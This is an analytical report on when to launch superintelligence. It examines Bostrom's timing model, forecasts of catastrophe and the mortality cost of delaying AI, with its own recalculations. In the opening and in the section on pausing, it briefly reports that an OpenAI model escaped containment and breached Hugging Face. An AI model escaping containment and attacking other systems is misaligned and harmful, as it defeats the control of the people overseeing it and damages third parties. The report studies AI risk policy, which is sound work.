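AI systems can now break into other computers. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The same article covers a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts estimated a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the much lower epidemic forecasts, because an AI could gain such a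 capability without anyone using it, and the survey also counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic.

Most cyberattacks cost money but kill nobody. An attack could lead to a catastrophe if it shut down electricity and water over a large area for months, or if it raised the risk of nuclear war by feeding false information to a nuclear warning system.

Defenders also have a better chance in this field than in biology. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can often help repair it, and a company can copy the repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. But somebody still has to install it, and hospitals and power stations often run old equipment that they can't easily update. A more intelligent AI wouldn't by itself change that.

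### Do forecasters expect the world to become safer?

If advanced AI is likely to end the other dangers, the forecast risk of catastrophe should fall after it has probably arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. They put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and the chance of catastrophe caused by AI at 2% and 5% by the same dates.

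Subtracting the AI hazard from the total leaves about 0.09% a year until 2050 and 0.06% a year from 2050 to 2100 (own calculation, using −ln(1 − P) for each period). The experts' answers therefore imply that the other risks will shrink by about a third. The medians come from separate questions, and some of the panel may doubt that superintelligence will exist by 2050. Even so, the figures give little support to the assumption that AI will remove the whole background hazard.

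In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk from AI because governments and society have less time to adapt. Assuming rapid progress, the experts attribute about two-thirds of this century's risk of catastrophe to AI, compared with half when they don't make that assumption.

The institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models. Each model's estimate of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was higher, typically by a factor of 1.42, under the assumption that AI would improve faster than the model had predicted. AI models' forecasts about AI deserve some caution, although one of the four matched superforecasters on the institute's own test in July 2026.

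Fast AI progress could bring new weapons as well as cures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers of very rapid AI-driven research, and better tools for cooperation among the benefits. AI could therefore end today's threats and still expose people to new ones.

### Would a pause freeze the world at its most dangerous point?

Accelerationists can accept all this evidence and use it to argue against a pause. They can say that if AI can already help attackers but is too weak to protect everyone else, stopping now would prolong the worst period, so it would be better to pass through it quickly. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, also takes this possibility seriously.

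The argument holds only if the danger stays high throughout the pause and falls soon after a launch. If AI made engineered pandemics five times as likely, the same increase that the median expert gave for smaller epidemics, Ord's background hazard would rise from 0.077% to about 0.21% a year. With a transition risk of 10% that falls by a tenth each year, the launch threshold in Binder's formula would then be 2.0%, and the best wait would shrink from 25 years to 15 (own calculation). A ten-year pause that halves the transition risk would increase total risk only if engineered pandemics became almost fifteen times as dangerous as Ord thinks. The argument is therefore a good reason to shorten a very long pause, but a much weaker reason to have no pause at all.

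Even this comparison favors the accelerationists, because it assumes that a safe launch would remove the danger immediately. Without a pause, attackers would get access to models more capable than today's before anyone had built the vaccine factories or installed the monitoring equipment, and perhaps long before. A pause holds back those models, and the experts expected the additional danger to come from them.

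A pause wouldn't completely stop the danger from growing. People would learn to get more out of existing models, and slower developers might catch up with the leaders. Biotechnology is also getting cheaper, and a pause that covered only new AI training wouldn't change that. Scharfman and Strahle put the cost of synthesising a pathogen at less than $100,000.

Defenders could also use the time, and much of what they need doesn't depend on general AI. Companies can check orders for synthetic DNA with existing software. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and test sewage for new germs. Scharfman and Strahle write that measures to reduce the risk already exist but there are no teams to put them in place. Narrow AI could continue to help with vaccines during a pause on superintelligence, as long as the rules didn't restrict it.

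The accelerationist argument is more convincing for threats that no existing defence could handle, which might include mirror bacteria. A superintelligence might find a defence that human scientists would need decades to discover. But it might also make such bacteria easy to build for the first time, in which case developing it sooner would help only if the defence were ready before anyone built them.

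## How does Bostrom's timing model arrive at short delays?

If the only aim is to avoid extinction, a 10% transition risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about 25 years, given Ord's estimate of the other dangers. With the same risk and rate of safety progress, the best launch date in the model Bostrom published in February 2026 is immediately. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and looks for the date that gives people alive today the most years of life. Some of those people die every day, so each year of waiting leaves fewer of them to benefit.

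### A patient who is already ill

Bostrom compares humanity deciding when to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding when to have bypass surgery. He thinks other writers' comparison to Russian roulette is misleading, because a person who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, whereas people who refuse superintelligence still age and die. Without surgery, the heart patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. It may be worth waiting for a more skilful surgeon, but not so long that the disease kills the patient first.

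The disease stands for ordinary mortality, the operation for the launch, and the surgeon's growing skill for safety research. The comparison makes hurrying look more urgent than Bostrom's own numbers do, since his patient has months to live and the average person has decades. It also leaves out the risk to people who never agreed to the launch, since a failed operation kills only the patient, who consented.

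### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He estimates that the average person alive today has 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would still die, mostly from accidents and other external causes, but at that rate they would live about 1,400 years on average.

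If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 as long as

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

So by life expectancy alone, a launch that would probably kill everybody is still better than no launch. This conclusion depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

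A reader of the online version objected that killing 97% of humanity to give the rest long lives would be monstrous, though it scores the same in this calculation. Bostrom replied that he meant only that launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on the strength of the simple model would be misleading. He pointed out that the calculation ignores how the extra years are shared out and how people feel about gambling with their lives.

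Comparing launch with never launching is also a weak test, because few supporters of a pause want it to be permanent. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to want superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom. The dispute is mostly about when to launch, which the 97% figure does little to settle.

### The formula for the best date

To find the best date, Bostrom needs three rates. Before the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. (That is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year, because he spreads the risk evenly over the 40 years instead of letting it rise with age.) After a successful launch, they die at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year. The transition risk falls at a rate r, as in Binder's model. The number of years that a person can expect to live if the launch comes at time T is then

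E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − p₀e^(−rT))/m₁

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date comes when waiting a little longer would bring as much benefit as harm. Let p be the transition risk that remains at that point. Further research lowers it at a rate of rp, and each reduction saves a chance at 1,400 years. But people die at a rate of m₀, and a fraction 1 − p of them would have survived the launch, so waiting loses chances at 1,400 years at a rate of m₀(1 − p). There is a small compensation, because people are alive during the wait. A year of ordinary life is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, which is m₁. Setting gains equal to losses gives

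rp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p)

and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The best wait is again ln(p₀/p*)/r, or zero if the risk is already below p*. Apart from the small term m₁, this is the formula from Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, with people's yearly risk of death in place of humanity's.

With safety progress of 10% a year (r = 0.105), the threshold is

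(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) = 18.6%

A transition risk of 20% takes eight months to fall to this level, and a risk of 50% takes a little over nine years. In the second case, 21% of the people alive today die during the wait, and the survivors then face an 18.6% risk of dying in the launch. A given person has a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch (own calculation).

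### What the basic model recommends

The table shows Bostrom's best waits for several starting risks, along with the threshold behind each row, which is calculated here from his formula.

| Safety progress per year | Launch threshold | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
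| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With no safety progress the threshold is the 97% of the choice between now and never, since waiting then achieves nothing. Very fast progress also leads to short waits, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest waits come from a high starting risk combined with slow but steady progress. (The published version of this table contains an error, which a reader found by recalculating it. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, whereas the paper gives 14.3.)

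Forecasters disagree about which column applies. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries would agree to a moratorium. At that level, waiting helps people alive today only if safety progress is faster than 37% a year (own calculation). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everybody at about 50%. Someone who shares Irving's view can use the model to argue for a delay of several years, though neither figure is exactly the risk of launching today.

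The rates of safety progress in the rows are just as uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI companies, assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is safety progress of 47% a year. If researchers could sustain that rate, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model would be almost five years (own calculation). This rate, like Bostrom's, is assumed rather than measured.

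For a given row and column, the exact wait often matters less than the table suggests. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, waiting the recommended eight months instead of launching at once adds less than a year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Waiting five years instead of eight months would lower life expectancy by about 2%, but it would also cut the risk that the launch kills everyone from 18.6% to 11.8% (own calculations from Bostrom's formula). Someone who cares even slightly about anything besides the length of present lives could therefore choose a considerably longer delay and lose little of the life expectancy that Bostrom measures.

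Some readers objected that the 1,400 years were arbitrary, and one claimed that a million or a billion years would have meant immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That is true if the choice is between launching now and never launching, but not if the choice is when to launch. A longer life increases the loss from a failed launch as well as the value of a safe one, so the threshold can't exceed m₀/(m₀ + r) at any lifespan. With safety progress of 10% a year, that limit is 19.2%, barely above 18.6%.

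Assuming a smaller gain in life expectancy changes the results much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall from 18.6% to 6.4%, and the best delay starting from a 50% risk would double to about 20 years (own calculation). Very short delays are best only if doctors can stop ageing soon after launch.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes how people value the years they might gain. Each change in the next table adds to the ones above it, and the starting risk is 50% throughout.

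| Version of the model | Best wait with 1% progress a year | Best wait with 10% progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for less (3% a year) | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

The first change is discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the later they come. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life now, while the 40 years that people already expect are worth 18. The reward for a successful launch shrinks from 35 times an ordinary life to less than twice, so people have more reason to protect what they have. Discounting also lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44% (own calculations). The 97% figure is a poor summary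 of what the paper supports, since a moderate preference for the near future more than halves it.

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the larger reward makes immediate launch the best choice again in the slow-progress case. But even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait from a 50% risk with 10% progress would be 3.6 years (own calculation), because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching it. Discounting can also become a reason to hurry once the later life is much better, since an impatient person dislikes waiting for it.

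Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, and the last change accounts for this. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, and he takes how much less from studies in health economics. The change lengthens most waits modestly. With 10% progress, his more cautious decision-maker still launches when the risk of killing everyone is 20.6%, and with 1% progress, when it is 47.9%.

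### Pausing once the system exists

So far, Bostrom has assumed that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety progress is steady. He drops both assumptions in a version with two phases: the time until developers have a general AI, and a deliberate pause before they release it. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work, and then to slow as they run out of easy problems.

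His first scenario starts with the general AI already built, and gives these figures for the pause:

| Part of the pause | Length | Safety progress per year | Share of the starting risk left at the end (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

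With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and launching then still carries a 26% risk. With a starting risk of 5% the best pause is 3.6 months, and with 80% it is 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends exactly where progress slows down in the table. The model therefore produces short pauses largely because Bostrom assumed a short burst of progress. If the second stage lasted five years instead of one, the best pause with a 50% starting risk would grow to about four years (own calculation, without diminishing value). Bostrom gives good reasons to expect a burst, but no evidence of how long it would last.

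The conclusion is stronger when Bostrom lets people choose the length of the first phase too. In one scenario, general AI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until it arrives. If the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch 3.7 years earlier than by default. Five more years of early research would lower the risk at launch from 26% to 20%, but 12% of the people alive today would die in the meantime (own calculation, at his annual death rate of 1/40). If the starting risk is 80%, the best plan is to launch 2.2 years after the system would have been ready by default.

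Nobody can build a general AI on demand. Bostrom says the length of the first phase depends largely on technical difficulty and competition, so a company or government may have more control over the length of the pause. He also thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equal change in the date general AI arrives.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a risk of pausing that Bostrom's model leaves out. Pausing at a given level of ability avoids the danger of further advances, but the existing system remains dangerous, though less so as researchers learn more about it. In Bostrom's model, a finished general AI can sit in a laboratory for years without adding any risk. But it might escape, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, or someone might steal it. That would be a reason for a shorter pause, or for pausing before anyone builds such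 a system.

### When death rates change

The death rate might also change once general AI is close. Bostrom thinks a sudden increase is more likely than a sudden fall, because dangerous uses of AI could spread quickly, while new medicines take time to reach patients. In the scenario where the system already exists and the starting risk is 20%, the best pause would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the death rate doubled to 1/20 a year at the start of the pause.

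If the death rate fell to 1/1,400 before the launch, people would already have the long lives that superintelligence was supposed to bring. The best pause, starting from a 50% risk, would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Bostrom also considers a case in which people merely become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten years.

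Bostrom tests this possibility without estimating how likely it is. One reader called that a serious omission in a paper that models eight schedules of safety progress, since any substantial chance that longevity research succeeds within a few decades lowers the expected harm from waiting. Bostrom agreed that such progress would make later dates better for existing people. He added that it had been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

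The best date also depends on a person's age and health. In the basic model with 10% safety progress, the launch threshold is 48% for someone with ten years left to live and 13% (own calculation) for someone with 60 years left. Using an average of 40 years hides this conflict between old and young.

### Testing before launch

Unlike the earlier versions, Bostrom's last version assumes that people don't know the transition risk. The risk when general AI first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Each test is weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five, but several failures in a row are strong evidence of danger.

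With testing, people decide after each result whether to launch or keep working, rather than choosing a date in advance. In the scenario where the system already exists, this raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the slower stage of research makes progress at 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch sooner when the results are good.

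The benefits of testing are small in the model, at most 3.6% by Bostrom's measure of welfare, partly because the modeled tests are crude. He expects real tests to help more by showing researchers what to fix. Tests help only if decision-makers are willing to stop when a system fails, and a company in a close race may not be.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means that developers should move quickly towards general AI and then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and release it widely. This conflicts with the advice of both Andreessen and people who want a pause now.

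Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new system of enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it's unclear who leads and that any lead amounts to a few months. That is too short for the 1.3-year pause his model often produces, so rivals would have to agree to stop or governments would have to make them. Moving fast could make such a pause harder if it intensifies the race, but in his model, reaching general AI sooner doesn't affect whether people can pause afterwards.

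Bostrom is more worried about government action, and he lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If campaigners warn of disaster and nothing happens, the public may ignore the next warning. He gives no probabilities for these harms, so readers can't weigh them against the safety a pause would add, and he doesn't give a similar list of the harms of hurrying.

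His last worry is that a short pause could become permanent. He compares decision-makers to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off at the edge of the cold water. In the basic model, a year of research lowers the starting risk for the next calculation, so people who recalculate every year find the remaining wait exactly a year shorter each time. A reader had suggested that they would always find the same number of years still to wait. The pause could become permanent if people abandon the plan or if safety research stops making progress.

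Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. It leaves out the interests of future generations. In the online discussion, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though it might form part of a better one. The researcher Jan Kulveit predicted in the same discussion that people would still quote the surgery comparison and the nautical phrase as general support for acceleration, and Bostrom called that plausible.

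### Which deaths drive the result?

Bostrom mentions wars, bioweapons and other global threats several times, and one of his fourteen warnings is that a pause would leave people exposed to them for longer. But none of his models has a separate term for global catastrophe. The death rate of 1/40 comes from life expectancy and median age, so it reflects ordinary mortality.

If a safe launch would remove Ord's background hazard of 0.077% a year, adding the missing term raises m₀ from 2.5% to 2.577% and leaves m₁ unchanged. The table shows how this and some other changes affect the basic model with 10% safety progress. All figures are this report's own calculations, except the waits in the first row.

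| Inputs | Launch threshold | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's own | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With Ord's background hazard added | 19.1% | 5 months | 9.1 years |
| With the specialists' hazard of catastrophe added, as if each one killed everyone | 19.6% | 2 months | 8.9 years |
| Launch removes only Ord's hazard and leaves ordinary mortality at 1/40 | 0.6% | 33 years | 42 years |

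Ord's hazard moves the threshold by half a percentage point, and the superforecasters' extinction estimate would move it by less than a hundredth of a point. The third row adds only one point, even though it greatly exaggerates the danger by treating every catastrophe as the end of humanity. Waits starting from a 20% risk shorten by a few months because that risk is so close to the threshold, but as the five-year example showed, differences of that size hardly affect life expectancy.

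The last row instead keeps the protection from catastrophe and removes the medical benefits. Starting from a 50% risk, the best delay then rises from nine years to 42. The short delays in the basic model therefore come almost entirely from the hope of ending death from disease and ageing.

Only a very high background hazard would change this. Raising the threshold from 18.6% to 30% would require a hazard of about 2.1% a year, some 27 times Ord's figure. At that rate, humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving the next hundred years without superintelligence (own calculation).

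In the online discussion, Bostrom mentioned the danger that civilisation might be destroyed before superintelligence arrives. He added that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be terrible for people alive today even if humanity later recovered. This is a fair reason for the third row to count catastrophes as well as extinction. He also wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace. On the published estimates, nearly all of that difference would come from individual safety.

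In the later versions of the model, impatience is also a reason for shorter delays. Bostrom notes that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch without an extremely long delay, as long as safety keeps improving, life afterwards would be much better and people prefer to have good things sooner.

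## How many deaths would a delay of general AI cause?

Bostrom's case for short delays assumes that the death rate is about three times the real one and that it falls as soon as AI is launched successfully. Population statistics can correct the first assumption. The second depends on how fast AI can improve medicine, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Who dies, and of what

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page kept up to date with United Nations data, puts deaths in 2025 at about 63 million. For 2026, *All countries*, a table from the French population research institute INED, projects 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in a population of 8.30 billion, or 64 million deaths (own calculation). The Global Burden of Disease study makes its own, slightly lower estimates. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy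 estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) puts deaths in 2023 at 60.1 million. The round figure of 62 million lies between these estimates.

Children under five accounted for 4.67 million of the deaths in 2023, about 8%. Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues report in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* that the average age at death rose from 46.8 in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023. It was 80.9 for women in rich countries and 38.0 for women in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because Africa's population is so young. Heart disease and stroke kill the most people. Disorders of newborn babies account for the most years of life lost, because a baby who dies loses a whole lifetime. Covid was the leading cause of death in 2021 but only the 20th by 2023.

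Deaths are also shifting to later ages. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) projects that more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s will occur at age 80 or older, up from 17% in 1995. The longer general AI takes to arrive, the more its effect on mortality will depend on what it can do for very old people.

### Ordinary deaths and expected deaths in a catastrophe

The superforecasters' estimates for dangers other than AI add up to a 0.076% yearly chance of catastrophe. If each catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, expected deaths would be

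0.00076 × 820 million = 0.62 million a year

Some of those catastrophes would kill everyone, and counting them in full raises the total to about 0.7 million. Ord's background hazard of 0.077% a year would mean 6.3 million expected deaths a year if every existential catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people. That figure is too high because his category includes disasters that people survive (own calculations).

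Ordinary mortality is about 100 times the first figure and ten times the last. Expected deaths from catastrophe would match ordinary mortality if the chance of extinction were 0.76% a year, or 53% over a century.

The number of deaths a delay would cause also depends on how much of each danger AI would remove, and it might remove much more of one than of the other. If general AI ended the whole background hazard but prevented only 1% of ordinary deaths, it would save about 620,000 people a year from ordinary causes, no more than the superforecasters' minimum for catastrophes. On Ord's figures, AI would have to prevent a tenth of ordinary deaths before medicine became the larger benefit. Anyone who doubts that AI will do much for medicine therefore can't rely on the figure of 62 million ordinary deaths a year.

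### The death rate in Bostrom's model

At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, 205 million people would die in the coming year. The rate is based on an average of 40 remaining years of life, which is reasonable, but it places the deaths much too early, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged and most of their risk of dying is decades away.

INED's regional figures show that a population can have a shorter life expectancy than another and still have a lower death rate. Life expectancy is 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe, but Africa's death rate is 7.5 per 1,000, compared with 11.4 in Europe. About 21% of Europeans are 65 or older, compared with 4% of Africans.

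With the real death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's launch threshold, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), becomes

(0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.105) = 6.1%

instead of 18.6%. The best wait from a transition risk of 20% is then

ln(0.20/0.061)/0.105 = 11.3 years

instead of eight months.

But a constant death rate of 0.76% is also unrealistic, because it implies that people would live another 132 years on average without any help from AI. The rate among people alive today will rise as they age, and the condition for the best date still holds if m₀ is the death rate at the time of launch. The third row of the table uses an assumed rise to 0.89% after ten years. In the last row, the rate after t years is 0.76% × e^(0.037t), which leaves the average person 40 years to live, as in Bostrom's model. All figures except Bostrom's own waits are new calculations that assume safety progress of 10%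 a year.

| Yearly death rate of people alive today | Risk at launch, starting from 20% | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2.5% (Bostrom) | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Constant at 0.76% | 6.1% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Rises slowly from 0.76% | 7.1% | 10 years | 17 years |
| Rises from 0.76% and leaves people 40 years on average | 8.3% | 8 years | 15 years |

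The last row probably exaggerates the rise over the next decade. Bostrom's figure of 40 more years of life is a little low, because people who have already survived to 30 can expect to live past 73. About ten years is therefore a fair estimate of the best delay if the risk starts at 20%.

This wait noticeably improves a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, unlike Bostrom's eight months. Even in the last row, that chance rises from 80% to 85% (own calculation).

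Even with the correction, launching at once is still best for people alive today if the transition risk is 5% and safety progress is 10% a year, because 5% is already below the corrected threshold. The correction has less effect in Bostrom's later models, where impatience is a second reason to hurry. In his scenario where general AI already exists and the starting risk is 50%, the correction lengthens the best pause only from 1.3 years to about two (own calculation, without diminishing value).

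Catastrophes matter slightly more with the corrected death rate, but ordinary mortality still makes up 91% of the combined rate (own calculation). Adding Ord's background hazard to the 0.76% death rate raises the threshold from 6.1% to 6.7% and shortens the 11-year wait by about a year.

### The people a delay would kill

Most of the people who die during a delay would probably have died without it too. If the first new treatments reach patients ten years after general AI arrives, a one-year delay neither causes nor prevents any deaths in the first ten years. The deaths it causes are among people who fall ill later, when the treatments would have been in use without the delay.

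Slow trials and hospitals mostly postpone the deaths caused by a delay, rather than reduce their number. Suppose general AI would eventually cut the death rate by a tenth, with the improvement spread evenly over the fifth to fifteenth years after its arrival. A one-year delay would leave patients a year behind throughout that decade, causing about 620,000 extra deaths a year, or 6.2 million in total. The total would be the same if the whole improvement came on the day general AI arrived (own calculation). It falls only if people use the delay to prepare faster trials and more factories, or find the same treatments without general AI.

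A lag makes little difference to Bostrom's threshold either. If death rates stayed at 0.76% for 20 years after a successful launch and only then fell, the threshold would drop from 6.1% to 6.0% (own calculation). The lag lowers the value of a successful launch from 1,400 years of life to about 1,220, but it does so whether the launch comes early or late. But for an 85-year-old, a 20-year lag removes nearly all the benefit.

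The number of deaths depends mainly on how far AI would eventually lower the death rate. For historical comparison, the GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators estimate that age-adjusted death rates fell by 66.6% between 1950 and 2023, an average of 1.5% a year. At that pace, death rates would fall by 78% over a century.

The next table shows how many deaths a one-year delay would cause, based on that pace. In the second and third rows, deaths each year are 62 million × e^(−0.015y), where y is medical progress so far, measured in years at the ordinary pace. AI speeds up progress for ten years, then the ordinary pace returns. The deaths caused by delay are the difference in deaths between a fast decade that starts now and one that starts a year later. The last column shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the chance that AI kills everybody for the expected number of lives saved to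 equal the number lost. All results are this report's own calculations.

| What general AI achieves | Deaths from a one-year delay | Cut in transition risk that would offset them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's death rate falls to 0.07% (Bostrom) | 56 million | 0.7 percentage points |
| A century of medical progress in ten years (Amodei) | 43 million | 0.5 points |
| Medical progress at twice the usual pace for ten years | 8 million | 0.1 points |
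| No medical benefit, but an end to Ord's background hazard, as if every disaster killed everyone | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| No medical benefit, but an end to the superforecasters' hazard, as if every catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity | 0.6 million | 0.008 points |

Even doubling the pace of medical progress for a decade would save more people than eliminating all of Ord's background hazard. Whether the medical benefit justifies hurrying depends on the transition risk. If that risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point, saving an expected 82 million lives, more than any row in the table. If the risk is 5% and falls at the same rate, the first year saves an expected 41 million, less than the first two rows.

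The medical figures are probably too high. They assume a population of fixed size and age, so they omit the later death of a person saved from a heart attack. Between 1950 and 2023, death rates at a given age fell by two-thirds, but the yearly number of deaths rose by 35% because the population grew and aged. Medicine lengthened lives without reducing the yearly number of deaths, and the harm from a delay would likewise mostly be lost years of life.

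Much of the progress since 1950 also came from saving children with vaccines, antibiotics and cleaner water. Doctors can't repeat that on the same scale now that children under five account for only 8% of deaths. To keep up the old pace, AI would have to be as effective against the diseases of old age.

### From a discovery to a patient

The first drugs designed with AI bear out Bostrom's point that new treatments take years to test.

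The best-known drug developed with AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and the company had a candidate for testing in about 18 months. The first volunteers took it in late 2021. In June 2025 Insilico and its partners published the results of a trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short and couldn't show whether patients live longer. It was published three and a half years after the first human dose, and AI had shortened only the work before that dose.

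Other candidates have failed. In May 2025 the company Recursion stopped developing a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, which it had found with the help of machine learning, because longer-term results did not confirm the early signs of benefit. A 2024 review of drugs discovered with AI found that 80% to 90% passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, close to the historical average. The number of drugs was small, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates before it could predict which ones would treat a disease.

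A much more capable AI might also predict whether a drug will work in people. That would save the years and money companies now spend on drugs that fail, and fewer patients would have to wait for a second or third attempt. Regulators would still want drugs tested in people, at least until such predictions had a long record of being right.

Many patients also die of conditions that doctors already know how to prevent. The United Nations describes most deaths of young children as largely preventable, and 95% of deaths under the age of five happen in 126 countries whose populations are still growing. According to INED, 25.9 of every 1,000 babies worldwide die before their first birthday, compared with 3.2 in Europe. With 132 million births a year, bringing the whole world to Europe's level would save about 3.0 million babies annually (own calculation) and would require no new discoveries. That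 is nearly five times the superforecasters' minimum for expected deaths in catastrophes. General AI could help by making countries richer or health workers more productive, but governments could also save many of these children during a pause.

New inventions also don't guarantee longer lives where people can afford them. The GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators found that death rates among people in their thirties rose by 49.9% between 2011 and 2023 in the rich countries of North America, where most of the leading AI companies are based. Naghavi and colleagues found that drug use had increased the chance of dying before 70 in rich countries.

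### How much faster could medicine go?

Amodei allows for some of these obstacles in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he forecasts up to a century of medical progress in a decade. He doesn't expect a thousand years of progress because experiments on living things take time, data are often missing, and laws and habits cause delays. He argues that many trials are slow because they test drugs that barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. A drug with a large effect would need a smaller and shorter trial.

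That argument works well for diseases that kill quickly but is weaker for prevention. A one-year trial can't show that a drug stops healthy people of 50 from having strokes at 75, however well the drug works. Researchers could measure blood pressure or some other early sign instead, but they would need to know that the sign predicts strokes. Amodei is also less confident that poor countries would receive the benefits quickly, and most of the deaths that medicine could most easily prevent happen there.

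He thinks AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, and points out that life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century. But that happened mainly because fewer people died young, while the age that the oldest people reached changed far less. A second doubling would require most people to live longer than anyone ever has, so the first is a limited guide to whether it could happen.

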